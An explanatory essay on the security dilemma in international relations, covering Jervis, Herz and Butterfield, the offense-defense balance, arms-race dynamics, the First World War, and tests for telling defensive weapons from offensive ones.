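# The security dilemma and the problem of telling defensive systems from offensive ones

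## What the security dilemma is

The security dilemma is the situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. A government that buys weapons, signs an alliance or puts its forces on alert may want only safety, but its neighbours now have more to fear, and they tend to respond in kind. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

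The definition comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). It argues that the dilemma's severity depends on the offense-defense balance (how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with defending it) and on distinguishability (whether others can tell arms that protect a state from arms that let it attack).

The security dilemma arises from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law, rather than that there is chaos. A state that fears invasion has no police to call. Jervis argued that anarchy can set even status-quo states against each other, meaning states that want to keep what they have and do not seek expansion.

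### Herz and Butterfield

John Herz, who coined the term, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that the problem arises wherever groups live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". Each group fears attack or domination, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" begins. Though he wrote in the first years of the atomic bomb, Herz thought the nuclear standoff was only the extreme form of a problem as old as history. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) traces the problem back to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

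The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he argued, historians often find that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had put them at cross-purposes. Herz stressed the structure in which groups live, while Butterfield stressed a failure of imagination, in which people know that their own motives are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could find them threatening.

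Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether statesmen could escape the dilemma. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion, whereas Herz believed that two adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own.

### Window bars and navies

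Jervis explained what is distinctive about security between states by comparing it with ordinary life. Someone who worries about crime can put bars on the windows, move to a safer district or avoid dark streets. These measures cost money and may fail, but only criminals have reason to object to them. Window bars, for example, can't be used to break into a neighbour's house.

As an island that depended on foreign trade and held colonies overseas, Britain before the First World War needed a fleet that could keep the shipping lanes open. Any fleet that could do this could also raid a coast, stop another country's merchant ships or cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the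 German army could conquer Britain, whereas for the British "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". The Germans, however, saw that in any quarrel Britain could seize their colonies and their trade.

Jervis called the English position half correct. Germany's navy was aimed at Britain, and he described German behaviour in the period as arrogant and erratic, so this was not simply a case of two innocent parties frightening each other. Britain's fleet illustrates the dilemma better. Britain needed it to protect supplies that travelled past other countries' shores, but a fleet able to do that also threatened every other country with a coast or a colony.

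### From arms to a spiral

The process starts with uncertainty about intentions. Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why no government can remove it. First, officials in one state can never fully know what officials in another are thinking, and those officials keep secrets and sometimes deceive. Second, weapons are ambiguous, since the same gun is defensive or offensive depending on who holds it. Even a correct judgment of another state's intentions can become outdated because, as Jervis pointed out, leaders who sincerely want to preserve the status quo cannot bind their successors to it.

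The security dilemma can arise between two states, A and B, that both accept the status quo. A cannot be sure of B's intentions, so it buys arms as insurance. B must then decide whether those arms are for protection or for changing the status quo, and whether to respond with a show of strength or with reassurance. Wrongly trusting A would expose B to coercion, while wrongly suspecting A would create hostility that neither side wanted. If B arms as a precaution, A faces the same decision about B, with less reason for optimism than it had at the start.

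Jervis thought the security dilemma becomes much worse when state A, knowing that its own arms are defensive, assumes that state B knows it too. A then sees no honest reason for B to object, and takes any objection as proof of bad intentions. Jervis found a clear example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed and cited the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars.

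A spiral can occur even when leaders reason soundly. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) noticed a gap in Jervis's account. If B has learned nothing new about A's motives, B has no grounds for thinking worse of A, and uncertainty alone does not justify assuming the worst. Glaser pointed to a solution from another political scientist, Andrew Kydd. If B believes that A *might* already feel secure, B can learn something about A's motives from A's decision to arm.

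In a hypothetical example, B thinks there is a 25 percent chance that A is greedy, meaning that A would expand even if it were already secure. The example also assumes that a greedy A would certainly arm.

- If B thinks that a peaceful A would arm only half the time, when it happened to feel afraid, then the sight of A arming should raise B's estimate from 25 to 40 percent.
- If B thinks that a peaceful A would always arm, the estimate stays at 25.
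- If B thinks as Acheson did, that a peaceful A has nothing to fear and so would never arm, it jumps to 100.

The middle case is the reassuring one, and it requires B to understand how frightened A is. B's worse opinion of A also helps explain another puzzle Glaser raised, namely why arming can leave A *less* safe than before. Jervis had said that a state's buildup brings it too little security because its rivals arm as well, but that explains only why A loses what it gained. A neighbour that has come to think A greedy is a further danger to A, in addition to the neighbour's new weapons.

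### Why the fear of exploitation matters most

Jervis used two simple games to show which part of the problem does the most work. The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone likes stag better than rabbit, so cooperation is everyone's first choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, and if the game is played once, defecting is the only rational move. Reading "cooperate" as staying disarmed and "defect" as arming, a state ranks the outcomes like this:

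| Outcome for the state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side arms | 1st | 2nd |
| It arms, its rival does not | 2nd | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd |
| Its rival arms, it does not | 4th | 4th |

The bottom two rows are the same for both games. The worst outcome in each is to be the only one without arms, and in the Stag Hunt, fear of that outcome is the only reason anyone defects.

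How much trust a state needs depends on how bad it would be to stay disarmed while its rival arms. If the Stag Hunt outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, staying disarmed makes sense as long as the state thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the worst outcome is instead a catastrophe worth −7, the state needs to be more than 90 percent sure, even though neither state has become greedier or more suspicious. Jervis makes the same point with a starving hunter, who will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because one missed meal would kill him.

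Countries differ in how long they can safely wait to respond to a possible threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take disturbances on the Continent calmly because, as an island, it had time to wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' politics. American officials disagreed about a similar risk when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

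Jervis also cited a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson ranked the options for building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson thought the railway would give Britain "a considerable defensive advantage" if only Britain built one, and Russia "a considerable offensive advantage" if only Russia did. If both built one, each would have spent a lot of money to be no better off, but he preferred that to letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. Jervis observed that the memorandum left out the possibility of neither side building. Nicholson also classed a railway to the same place as defensive or offensive depending on which country built it.

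Cooperation is still possible. If players expect to keep interacting indefinitely, the Prisoner's Dilemma comes to resemble the Stag Hunt, and each would give up the power to defect if the others did too. Inspection also helps, as does dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that one betrayal does little harm.

Jervis thought the cure was to make states harder to hurt, with one exception. The problem remains when a state is invulnerable because it is more powerful than most others, since its safety gives it a base from which to exploit them. Such a state would lose little if relations broke down altogether, so the others have "few hostages for its good behavior", and they grow apprehensive and arm. Jervis most liked an arrangement in which a state can survive being cheated but still loses a great deal, over the long run, if cooperation collapses. He called this kind of invulnerability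 mostly passive, because it gives some protection but the state cannot use it to threaten anyone.

### Real aggressors and ordinary arms races

A conflict with a real aggressor can look just like a security dilemma to a government involved in it. Booth and Wheeler call such a conflict a strategic challenge. They say the dilemma ends once a government decides that another state definitely threatens it, though that decision may be wrong. Mistaking an aggressor for a nervous defender of the status quo can do more harm than the opposite error. Jervis, who helped make the dilemma widely known, warned that awareness of it makes this mistake easier. Many in Britain believed that the First World War had been an avoidable accident, and so were ready to believe that Hitler wanted only limited and legitimate changes. Their policy might have suited a Germany with such aims, but Jervis wrote that it "helped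 destroy Europe".

Scholars disagree about how sharply to separate security dilemmas from conflicts involving greedy states. Randall Schweller has argued that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. Glaser rejects this, noting that greedy states may also want security and so can feel threatened too. He adds that when a peaceful state faces a greedy rival, expansion gains some value as protection, which shifts the peaceful state's preferences from those of the Stag Hunt to those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Cold War, the standard example of a security dilemma, is also in doubt. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Gavin recalls realising from a later article by Jervis that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. When Gavin asked him what, in that case, would count as a security dilemma, Jervis replied with questions of his own.

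Arms races overlap with the security dilemma but are distinct from it. Two greedy states can race because each wants to conquer the other, without any misunderstanding. The dilemma can also operate through land or alliances, with no race in weapons. In Glaser's example, a state moves into part of a buffer zone for safety, which prompts its adversary to take the rest. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he discovered a new sphere that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further from India.

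### Nuclear deterrence

Jervis took it as generally agreed that no defense against nuclear weapons is possible, and that attack makes no sense because the victim will destroy the attacker in return. This deterrence depends on each side having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, which is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they are used. Strategists call the condition in which both sides have this ability mutual assured destruction. For Jervis, it had much the same effect as a strong advantage for the defense. Both sides can have second-strike capability at once, neither gains by shooting first in a crisis, and a state can cancel out its rival's expensive efforts to acquire a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own missiles. Each side is safe from direct attack only because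 neither can protect itself from retaliation, and they can still quarrel over allies and distant interests.

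## The offense-defense balance

Jervis defines the offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. When the defense has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera argued that conquest is almost never easier than defense in absolute terms, so he used a looser standard and called a period offense-dominant when conquest was easier than usual.

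Jervis split the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. The answers often go together, because cheap offense encourages both sides to buy offensive forces and then to use them early. But the relative cost of offense and defense mostly affects arms races, while the advantage of striking first affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

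### What it costs to keep up

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent 100 and an attacker would have to spend 300 to break through, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favors the defense.

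The offense-defense balance is defined for a particular pair of states, since geography and much else differ from one pair to the next. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, illustrates this with Napoleon's campaigns. His armies moved quickly through Austria and Prussia because they could live off rich farmland. Russia was poorer and more thinly farmed, so in 1812 he had to bring long supply columns, which slowed him down and made it harder to force a decisive battle. The balance was therefore less favorable to attack when he invaded Russia.

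Glaser and Kaufmann also meant the ratio to describe whole wars rather than single battles. They assumed that both sides choose the best forces and plans open to them, so the mistakes of particular generals do not affect the balance. In 1940 Germany put nearly all its armour into ten independent Panzer divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry. Bressler and colleagues treat the German doctrine as having shifted the balance towards attackers. Under Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, the balance already reflected the advantage that tanks, used well, gave attackers, and the outcome in 1940 was partly due to a French mistake.

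Whether an arms race stops depends on how much each state must add to offset the other's additions. Suppose each state needs to add only half as much as the other to feel as safe as it did before. If state A adds 100 to its forces, state B adds 50, A answers with 25, B answers with 12.5, and the additions shrink towards zero. If the offense has the advantage, each state may instead have to add 120 for every 100 the other adds. Then B adds 120, A adds 144, B adds about 173, and the additions keep growing.

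| Total added so far | Each matches half: A | Each matches half: B | Each adds 120 per 100: A | Each adds 120 per 100: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one exchange | 100 | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| After two | 125 | 63 | 244 | 293 |
| After three | 131 | 66 | 451 | 542 |
| In the end | 133 | 67 | no limit | no limit |

An arms race levels off whenever the two states' rates of response, multiplied together, come to less than 1. If A has to add 120 for every 100 that B adds, but B has to add only 50 for every 100 that A adds, perhaps because B sits behind mountains, the product is 0.6. A race that starts with A adding 100 then levels off at 250 for A and 125 for B. One state's strong defensive position can therefore stop a race that its rival's position would have kept going.

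This arithmetic assumes that each side wants only to regain its former level of safety. Jervis set a similar condition when he said that status-quo states can probably avoid an arms race if the defense has the advantage and their demands for security are reasonable. A government that insists on a margin over its rival may answer 100 with 120 even if 50 would have been enough.

Expressing the offense-defense balance as a single ratio assumes that the ratio stays the same however much both sides spend. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe questioned this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and in both cases found that growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

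In a simplified model of cyberattack, more searching by both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found and repaired. If each finds 10 percent, the attacker should end up with about 9 usable flaws. If each finds half, the attacker should have about 25. If each finds 90 percent, the attacker should have about 9 again, because the defender has repaired most of what the attacker finds.

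Van Evera noticed that large armies helped the offense in Napoleon's time because they could sweep past border forts without leaving most of their men behind to besiege them. Once armies grew big enough to cover a whole frontier, as on the Western Front in the First World War, their size helped the defense because attackers no longer had a flank to go around.

When both sides expand in proportion, the attacker can gain an advantage over a shield, meaning any system that stops attacks by detecting and neutralizing them. Suppose a missile shield fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and hits 80 percent of the time. Against 10 missiles, 10 interceptors let about 2 through. Against 100 missiles, 100 interceptors let about 20 through, which leaves the defender much worse off if its aim is to keep its cities from being hit at all. If the attacker then builds 30 more missiles and the defender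 builds no more interceptors, all 30 also get through because the shield has run out of interceptors, which strategists call saturation.

A missile shield that works well against a small arsenal may do little against a large one, so a rival can respond by building more missiles. Jervis's question about the relative cost of offense and defense applies here. If a missile costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the shield's owner must outspend its rival to keep up.

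### Who gains from striking first

Van Evera used an example to show that the easier offense is, the more a state gains by moving first and the more it stands to lose by waiting. In the example, a surprise attack turns a 2 to 1 disadvantage in forces into a 2 to 1 advantage. If attackers need 3 to 1 to conquer, the surprise achieves very little. If they need only 1.5 to 1, the attacker goes from being open to conquest to being able to conquer.

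A state can then attack out of fear. Jervis quoted Bismarck, who once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, but also thought no government that considered a war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose when it began. Jervis compared the situation to that of a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. He thought this dilemma, as well as racism, could account for many shootings of innocent people.

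When offense is easy, states also behave differently long before a crisis. If wars are short, a country has no time to convert its economy to weapons production after the fighting starts, so it keeps large forces ready in peacetime. It also has no time to find allies, so it forms alliances in advance, and states tend to divide into two camps. Van Evera added that governments become more secretive and break agreements more readily, because a small advantage gained by cheating can grow into a large one. He also argued that states buy more of whatever works, so when offense works they buy offensive forces, which makes conquest easier still.

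When the defense has the advantage, a state that fears an attack is better off preparing for one than striking first, and several states can prepare at once without frightening each other.

The offense-defense balance depends partly on where weapons are vulnerable. Bombers or missiles that an enemy can easily destroy at their bases give their owner a reason to use them early. Jervis pointed out that weapons that are easy to destroy only after launch do not create the same pressure. Geography also affects the balance. Balfour valued Afghanistan's lack of roads and railways because it kept Russia from using its greater numbers against India. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which complicated invasion in both directions.

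States have sometimes tried to build such barriers by treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan could still have taken the Philippines, but it could not have gone much further. An American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases on the way, and until 1930 no treaty limited the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines Japan could build to wear that fleet down. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Jervis thought the arrangement worked, at least temporarily.

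### Beliefs about the offense before 1914

States act on what they believe the balance to be, and the best-known case of a wrong belief is the First World War. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most European leaders expected the next war to be the same. Napoleon III had thought in 1870 that he would have plenty of time to win Austria as an ally, and leaders did not want to repeat his mistake. Governments therefore formed long-term alliances and raised their defense budgets sharply when a rival did. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre argued for a larger French standing army because reservists would take three to four weeks to mobilize, by which time, he said, "the affair will already have been settled".

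Once war seemed likely in 1914, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a lead that could not be made up. Each also knew that the other thought so. Jervis argued that the old question of whether Germany wanted to become a world power or only to protect its position is therefore somewhat misleading. If attacking seems the best way both to expand and to avoid decline, states with either aim will attack.

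The navies, by contrast, prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war. Churchill gave a speech threatening to dig the German fleet out of its harbours like rats, but everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made this impossible. In the same crisis, the same governments felt much less pressure to attack at sea than on land, because they thought the defense was stronger at sea.

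In the First World War, defenders on land had a large advantage, contrary to what the European powers had expected, because of machine guns, accurate rifles, barbed wire and trenches. Van Evera adds that railways let defenders bring up reinforcements faster than invaders could, because the defenders tore up the track as they retreated and kept full use of the lines behind them. Jervis thought that if the powers had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. War might still have come, but not because they feared attacking second.

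Some historians and political scientists doubt that leaders in 1914 misjudged the war so badly. Jervis noted that Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, feared what a war would bring, and that Grey, the British foreign secretary, said the lamps were going out all over Europe. Keir Lieber went further in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), arguing from newer work on the German archives that German planners expected a long and costly war and chose it anyway. If Lieber is right, the war is better evidence of German ambition than of the security dilemma.

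Between the wars, Britain and France made the opposite mistake of expecting the defense to dominate as it had in 1918. They thought a relaxed military posture was safe, so Germany had little to fear from them. But Hitler wanted a way to break the stalemate, and found it in fast-moving armoured attacks. Three months into the Second World War, the French prime minister still thought the Western Front was deadlocked and that whichever side attacked would suffer enormous casualties. Germany defeated France the following summer.

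### Testing the theory across eras

Van Evera tried to find out whether the pattern holds more widely. He used three cases: Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789. For Europe he divided the period into eras and scored each one on whether military and diplomatic conditions favoured aggressors or defenders, on what elites believed, and on how much the great powers fought. His overall scores are these, where "medium" means that things were in between:

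| Era | Conditions favoured | Elites thought they favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | medium | medium | medium |
| 1792–1815 | aggressors | aggressors | high |
| 1815–56 | defenders | defenders | low |
| 1856–71 | aggressors | aggressors | medium |
| 1871–90 | defenders | defenders | low |
| 1890–1918 | defenders | aggressors | high |
| 1919–45 | aggressors | aggressors | high |
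| 1945–1990s | defenders | defenders | low |

Stephen Van Evera concluded that war is weakly related to the real offense-defense balance and strongly related to the perceived one. He also found that elites regularly overestimated the advantage of attacking. In 1792, for example, a Prussian leader told his officers not to buy too many horses because the French "army of lawyers" would soon be beaten and they would be home by autumn.

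This test is suggestive but small. Van Evera estimated the scores himself, knowing which eras had been violent. His scores for belief and reality differ in only one era, 1890–1918, so the case that belief is the stronger influence depends heavily on the years before 1914, which historians argue about most.

His measure also includes diplomacy, especially whether outside powers were willing to help the victims of aggression. He rates 1856–71 as favorable to aggressors because Britain and Russia had lost interest in maintaining the balance of power on the Continent, which left Prussia free to fight Denmark, Austria and France. That is a reasonable account of those wars, but it is hard to call it a fact about weapons. Because the measure can change without any new weapon, it is of limited help in predicting how a new weapon will affect the offense-defense balance.

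In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Lieber considered only military technology. He used railways, the new artillery and small arms of the nineteenth century, the tank, and nuclear weapons to test the common rule of thumb that better mobility helps the attacker and better firepower helps the defender. He found that the rule did not fit the cases well. Railways, for example, were the clearest improvement in mobility of the nineteenth century, yet Van Evera lists them among the things that made the defense so strong in 1914. Lieber also found that leaders' beliefs about which side technology favoured had little effect on their decisions to go to war.

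Other quantitative studies disagree about whether the balance affects conflict. Karen Ruth Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?* (2003), divided the years from 1800 to 1997 into periods in which offense, defense or nuclear deterrence dominated. She found that great powers attacked and conquered one another more often when offense dominated than when defense did, and least often under deterrence. In *Offense-Defense Theory: An Empirical Assessment* (2005), Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney found little statistical support for the claim that the balance affects the likelihood of wars or lesser military disputes.

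I would give these results less weight than the number of years and disputes they cover would otherwise justify. If Glaser and Kaufmann are right that each pair of states has its own balance, a single score for a whole era combines pairs as different as France–Austria and France–Russia.

The political scientist James Fearon argued that the theory may have the effect backwards. If conquest is easy, losing a war is more likely to mean losing everything, which ought to make states more careful. Van Evera accepted this logic but replied that history offers very few examples of leaders who argued for caution on these grounds.

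### Can anyone know the balance in advance?

The most serious objection to the idea is that nobody can measure the balance until a war has revealed it. Jervis conceded that there is "no simple way to determine which is dominant", and gave the example of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which cheap guided missiles destroyed many tanks and aircraft. Early analysts concluded that the defense had regained the advantage, since a country could buy missiles at $20,000 each rather than tanks at half a million dollars. Further study of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis could not give a firm judgment.

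Bressler and colleagues list other wars that the attacker expected to be quick but that became long struggles, including Japan's invasion of China in 1937, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. The objection is that if governments with everything at stake keep misjudging how long their wars will last, scholars who label an era "offense-dominant" may simply be basing the label on how its wars turned out.

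Glaser and Kaufmann replied that military planners make such estimates all the time. They work out how many divisions it would take to break through a given front and what that would cost. The balance is no harder to estimate than the outcome of a war, which states have to estimate anyway. The estimates may be poor, but they are still possible to make.

Some people anticipated the kind of war that began in 1914. Ivan Bloch, a banker from Warsaw, argued in *The Future of War* in the 1890s that modern rifles would drive armies into trenches and make a war between great powers close to unwinnable. Most general staffs had access to the same information but did not reach the same conclusion.

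Van Evera answers differently, arguing that the theory can work through beliefs. Leaders who think the offense is strong will act as if it were, and a historian can learn what they thought from what they wrote. This helps explain past wars, but it is less help to a government choosing what to build now. That government has to judge both what its weapons can do and what its rival will believe they can do. The two can differ a lot, which matters particularly for a shield that has never faced a real attack. Its owner and its rival may both be guessing how well it would work, and caution gives the owner reason to guess low and the rival reason to guess high.

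### When an advantage for the offense leaves states better off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe used a formal model to argue that most writers are only partly right to assume that an advantage for the offense is bad for everyone. In the model, two identical states spend part of their income on arms and then decide whether to attack. If there is a war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never has to spend on arms again. A single number represents the offense-defense balance, and the higher it is, the better an attacker's chance of winning with given forces.

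The cost of arms in peacetime strongly affects whether a state gains by attacking. Suppose each of two states has an income of 1 a year, spends 0.2 of it on arms, and gets half of a disputed good worth 0.2. Each values a year's income at 90 percent of the same income a year earlier. The winner of a war would value the loser's territory at 0.5 a year, and the war would cost the winner 0.3 a year. By the model's formula, peace is worth 9 to each state, and attacking is better than peace only if the chance of winning is above about 66 percent. If arms spending doubles to 0.4, peace is worth only 7, and the threshold falls to about 51 percent. The states don't value the territory or the disputed good any more than before, but war is more attractive because it would end a larger expense.

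If war would be harmful enough to both states, neither will attack, even if victory is certain. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons could deter attack in this way, separately from any effect they have on the offense-defense balance.

In the model, a strong defense can also encourage a kind of war. If the defense has the advantage but the prize is large, each side would like the other to attack. The German commander Erich von Falkenhayn seems to have reasoned this way at Verdun in 1916. He planned to seize high ground near the city and let the French wear themselves out trying to retake it, and he expected five French casualties for every two German ones. But his troops failed to take some of the high ground and advanced past their limited objectives to weaker positions. The battle lasted most of the year and killed or wounded over 700,000 men, in similar numbers on both sides.

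Bressler and colleagues' main result is that the welfare of states follows a U shape as the advantage shifts from defense to offense. States do best when the defense has a very strong advantage, because peace holds and costs little. As the offense improves, they have to spend more to deter each other, so they are worse off even at peace. Beyond some point war breaks out, and further improvements in the offense then raise welfare, because wars end sooner and because states spend less on arms as being the attacker starts to matter more than having the bigger army. Spending on arms is most effective when neither attacker nor defender has an edge, so states arm most heavily and wars are most destructive at that point.

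Their historical examples are Japan and China. Warlords in Japan fought each other for more than a century, until new weapons and better organization let three successive leaders unite the country by conquest around 1600. In China, the state of Qin ended the Warring States period in 221 BC with a nine-year campaign.

Van Evera uses the same Chinese centuries as evidence for the opposite view, since he thinks the balance moved towards the offense during them and predicts that warfare rose with it. Both views can be right, because fighting can grow worse as conquest gets easier and then stop when someone has conquered everyone. Which view readers find more persuasive will depend on how much weight they give the later peace against the earlier wars.

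I don't think the model is very reassuring for a state whose rival has a strong offense. It adds up the payoffs of states, and a state that loses gets nothing from then on, so the winner receives all the gains from a decisive war. The peace it describes comes from having only one state left. Bressler and colleagues themselves say that states are best off when the defense has a large advantage, that leaders have often overrated the offense, and that uniting by agreement is better than uniting by conquest.

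## Telling defensive arms from offensive ones

A state that is hard to conquer can still frighten its neighbours, because an army strong enough to hold a border is often strong enough to cross it. Jervis therefore treated distinguishability, meaning whether others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, separately from the offense-defense balance.

Distinguishability, the ability to tell offense from defense, can apply to a weapon, a posture or a use. A posture is the whole of a state's forces, their location and the plans for using them. A use is what an army does with its weapons. Tanks are good for attacking, but a state that keeps a hundred of them well behind its border, ready to throw back an invader, may have a defensive posture. If it sends them over the border, it is attacking, even if its plan was defensive.

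Observers can examine a weapon in peacetime and learn much about a state's military posture from satellites and spies, although plans are easy to hide. They can't see how a weapon will be used until it is used, when it is too late for the knowledge to help much. Many arguments that offensive and defensive arms can't be told apart show only that a weapon has more than one use, which matters less if the posture around it is easy to interpret.

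### Why a clear difference would matter so much

Jervis thought that an advantage for the defense could only ease the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces "comes close to abolishing it". If a state buys protection that is useless for attack, its neighbours are no worse off and have no reason to arm in reply.

Robert Jervis argued that if defensive arms can be told from offensive ones, and the defense is at least as strong as the offense, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy. Fewer conflicts then start from a mistaken belief that the other side wants to expand. Peaceful states also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. If a neighbour would need three years to build an armoured force, and a state could build enough anti-tank defenses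 in one, the state can keep a small army until the neighbour starts building tanks.

The remaining benefit is that peaceful states can agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. President Roosevelt told the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933 that if every nation gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defenses "automatically will become impregnable". Such treaties have been rare, and Jervis cited only the Washington naval agreements and the treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. He thought they were rare either because states are not always willing to guarantee each other's security or because offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones.

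Some dangers would remain even if states could tell defensive arms from offensive ones with certainty. If offense is much stronger than defense, conquest remains possible, and a peaceful state may find defensive arms so expensive that it buys offensive ones and alarms its neighbours. A state with a harmless posture today may also change its aims later.

### Tests of a defensive system

Jervis based several tests for telling defensive weapons from offensive ones on the idea that defense means keeping the other side out of your territory. A purely defensive weapon can do that without being able to enter the enemy's land.

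The clearest sign that arms are defensive is immobility. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference counted armaments as purely defensive if they were "incapable of mobility by means of self-contained power", or if moving them took a long time. Forts and fixed guns meet this test, as do early-warning systems and nuclear land mines that seal off an invasion route. Jervis thinks a state with little besides these and just enough soldiers to operate them would hardly threaten anyone.

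Short range is a weaker sign that a weapon is defensive, because short-range fighters and anti-aircraft missiles can move forward with an army. But they can't strike deep inside the enemy's country. In the early 1970s the United States and Israel would have been more alarmed if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. Ships with a very short range are useful only for defending a coast.

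Some forces fight well only on their own soil, which has the same effect as being unable to move. Passive resistance is the extreme case, since a population can refuse to cooperate with an occupier but can hardly use that refusal to invade another country. Guerrillas are defensive to the extent that they depend on civilians who would help them only against a foreign invader. If guerrillas could fight equally well abroad, and it took ten soldiers to deal with each of them, guerrilla war would be one of the most threatening weapons a state could have. Citizen militias often lack both the training and the will for conquest. Jervis also applied the idea to alliances. Fear holds a coalition of roughly equal states together better than hope of gain does, because the members would expect to quarrel over the spoils, so such coalitions usually defend the status quo.

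Weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Laws against concealed weapons rest on the same reasoning. A nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper argued that knives and sword canes were useless for defense, and that anyone who carried one had prepared himself for homicide.

The table applies these tests to four kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | Can it move? | How far does it reach? | Does it need home ground? | Does it need surprise? |
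|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border fort | No | As far as its guns | Yes | No |
| Fixed coastal gun | No | Some way out to sea | Yes | No |
| Anti-aircraft missile | Often | Over the nearby battlefield | No, if mobile | No |
| Tank | Yes | Deep into enemy territory | No | No, but surprise helps |

Forts rank as the most defensive arms, though a fort built right on the frontier can shelter troops gathering for an attack. Coastal guns also seem defensive, but this depends on geography. A gun with a range of 20 kilometres on an open coast threatens only ships that come close, but on a strait 10 kilometres wide it can shell the opposite shore and stop a neighbour's trade. A mobile anti-aircraft missile can accompany an invading army, even though it seems defensive because it can hit only aircraft that come within its range.

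Tanks count as offensive by most of the tests, yet defenders want them too. The strategist Bernard Brodie noted that German tanks led the thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, and that a properly concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Jervis accepted this and proposed a further test, asking which side would still need the weapon if the other had none. France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but Germany would have needed them regardless, because they offered the only chance of breaking through the French lines.

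Brodie considers how a weapon could be used, while Jervis replies by asking which state has an independent reason to buy it. His reply also shows why a weapon can be offensive on balance and still have some use in defense. But it does not reveal the buyer's motive, since a government that saw French tanks in 1938 could not tell from the tanks alone whether France would have bought them anyway.

### Four worlds

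Jervis combined distinguishability with the offense-defense balance to get four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous" | The security dilemma operates, but states' needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states get warning | "Doubly stable" |

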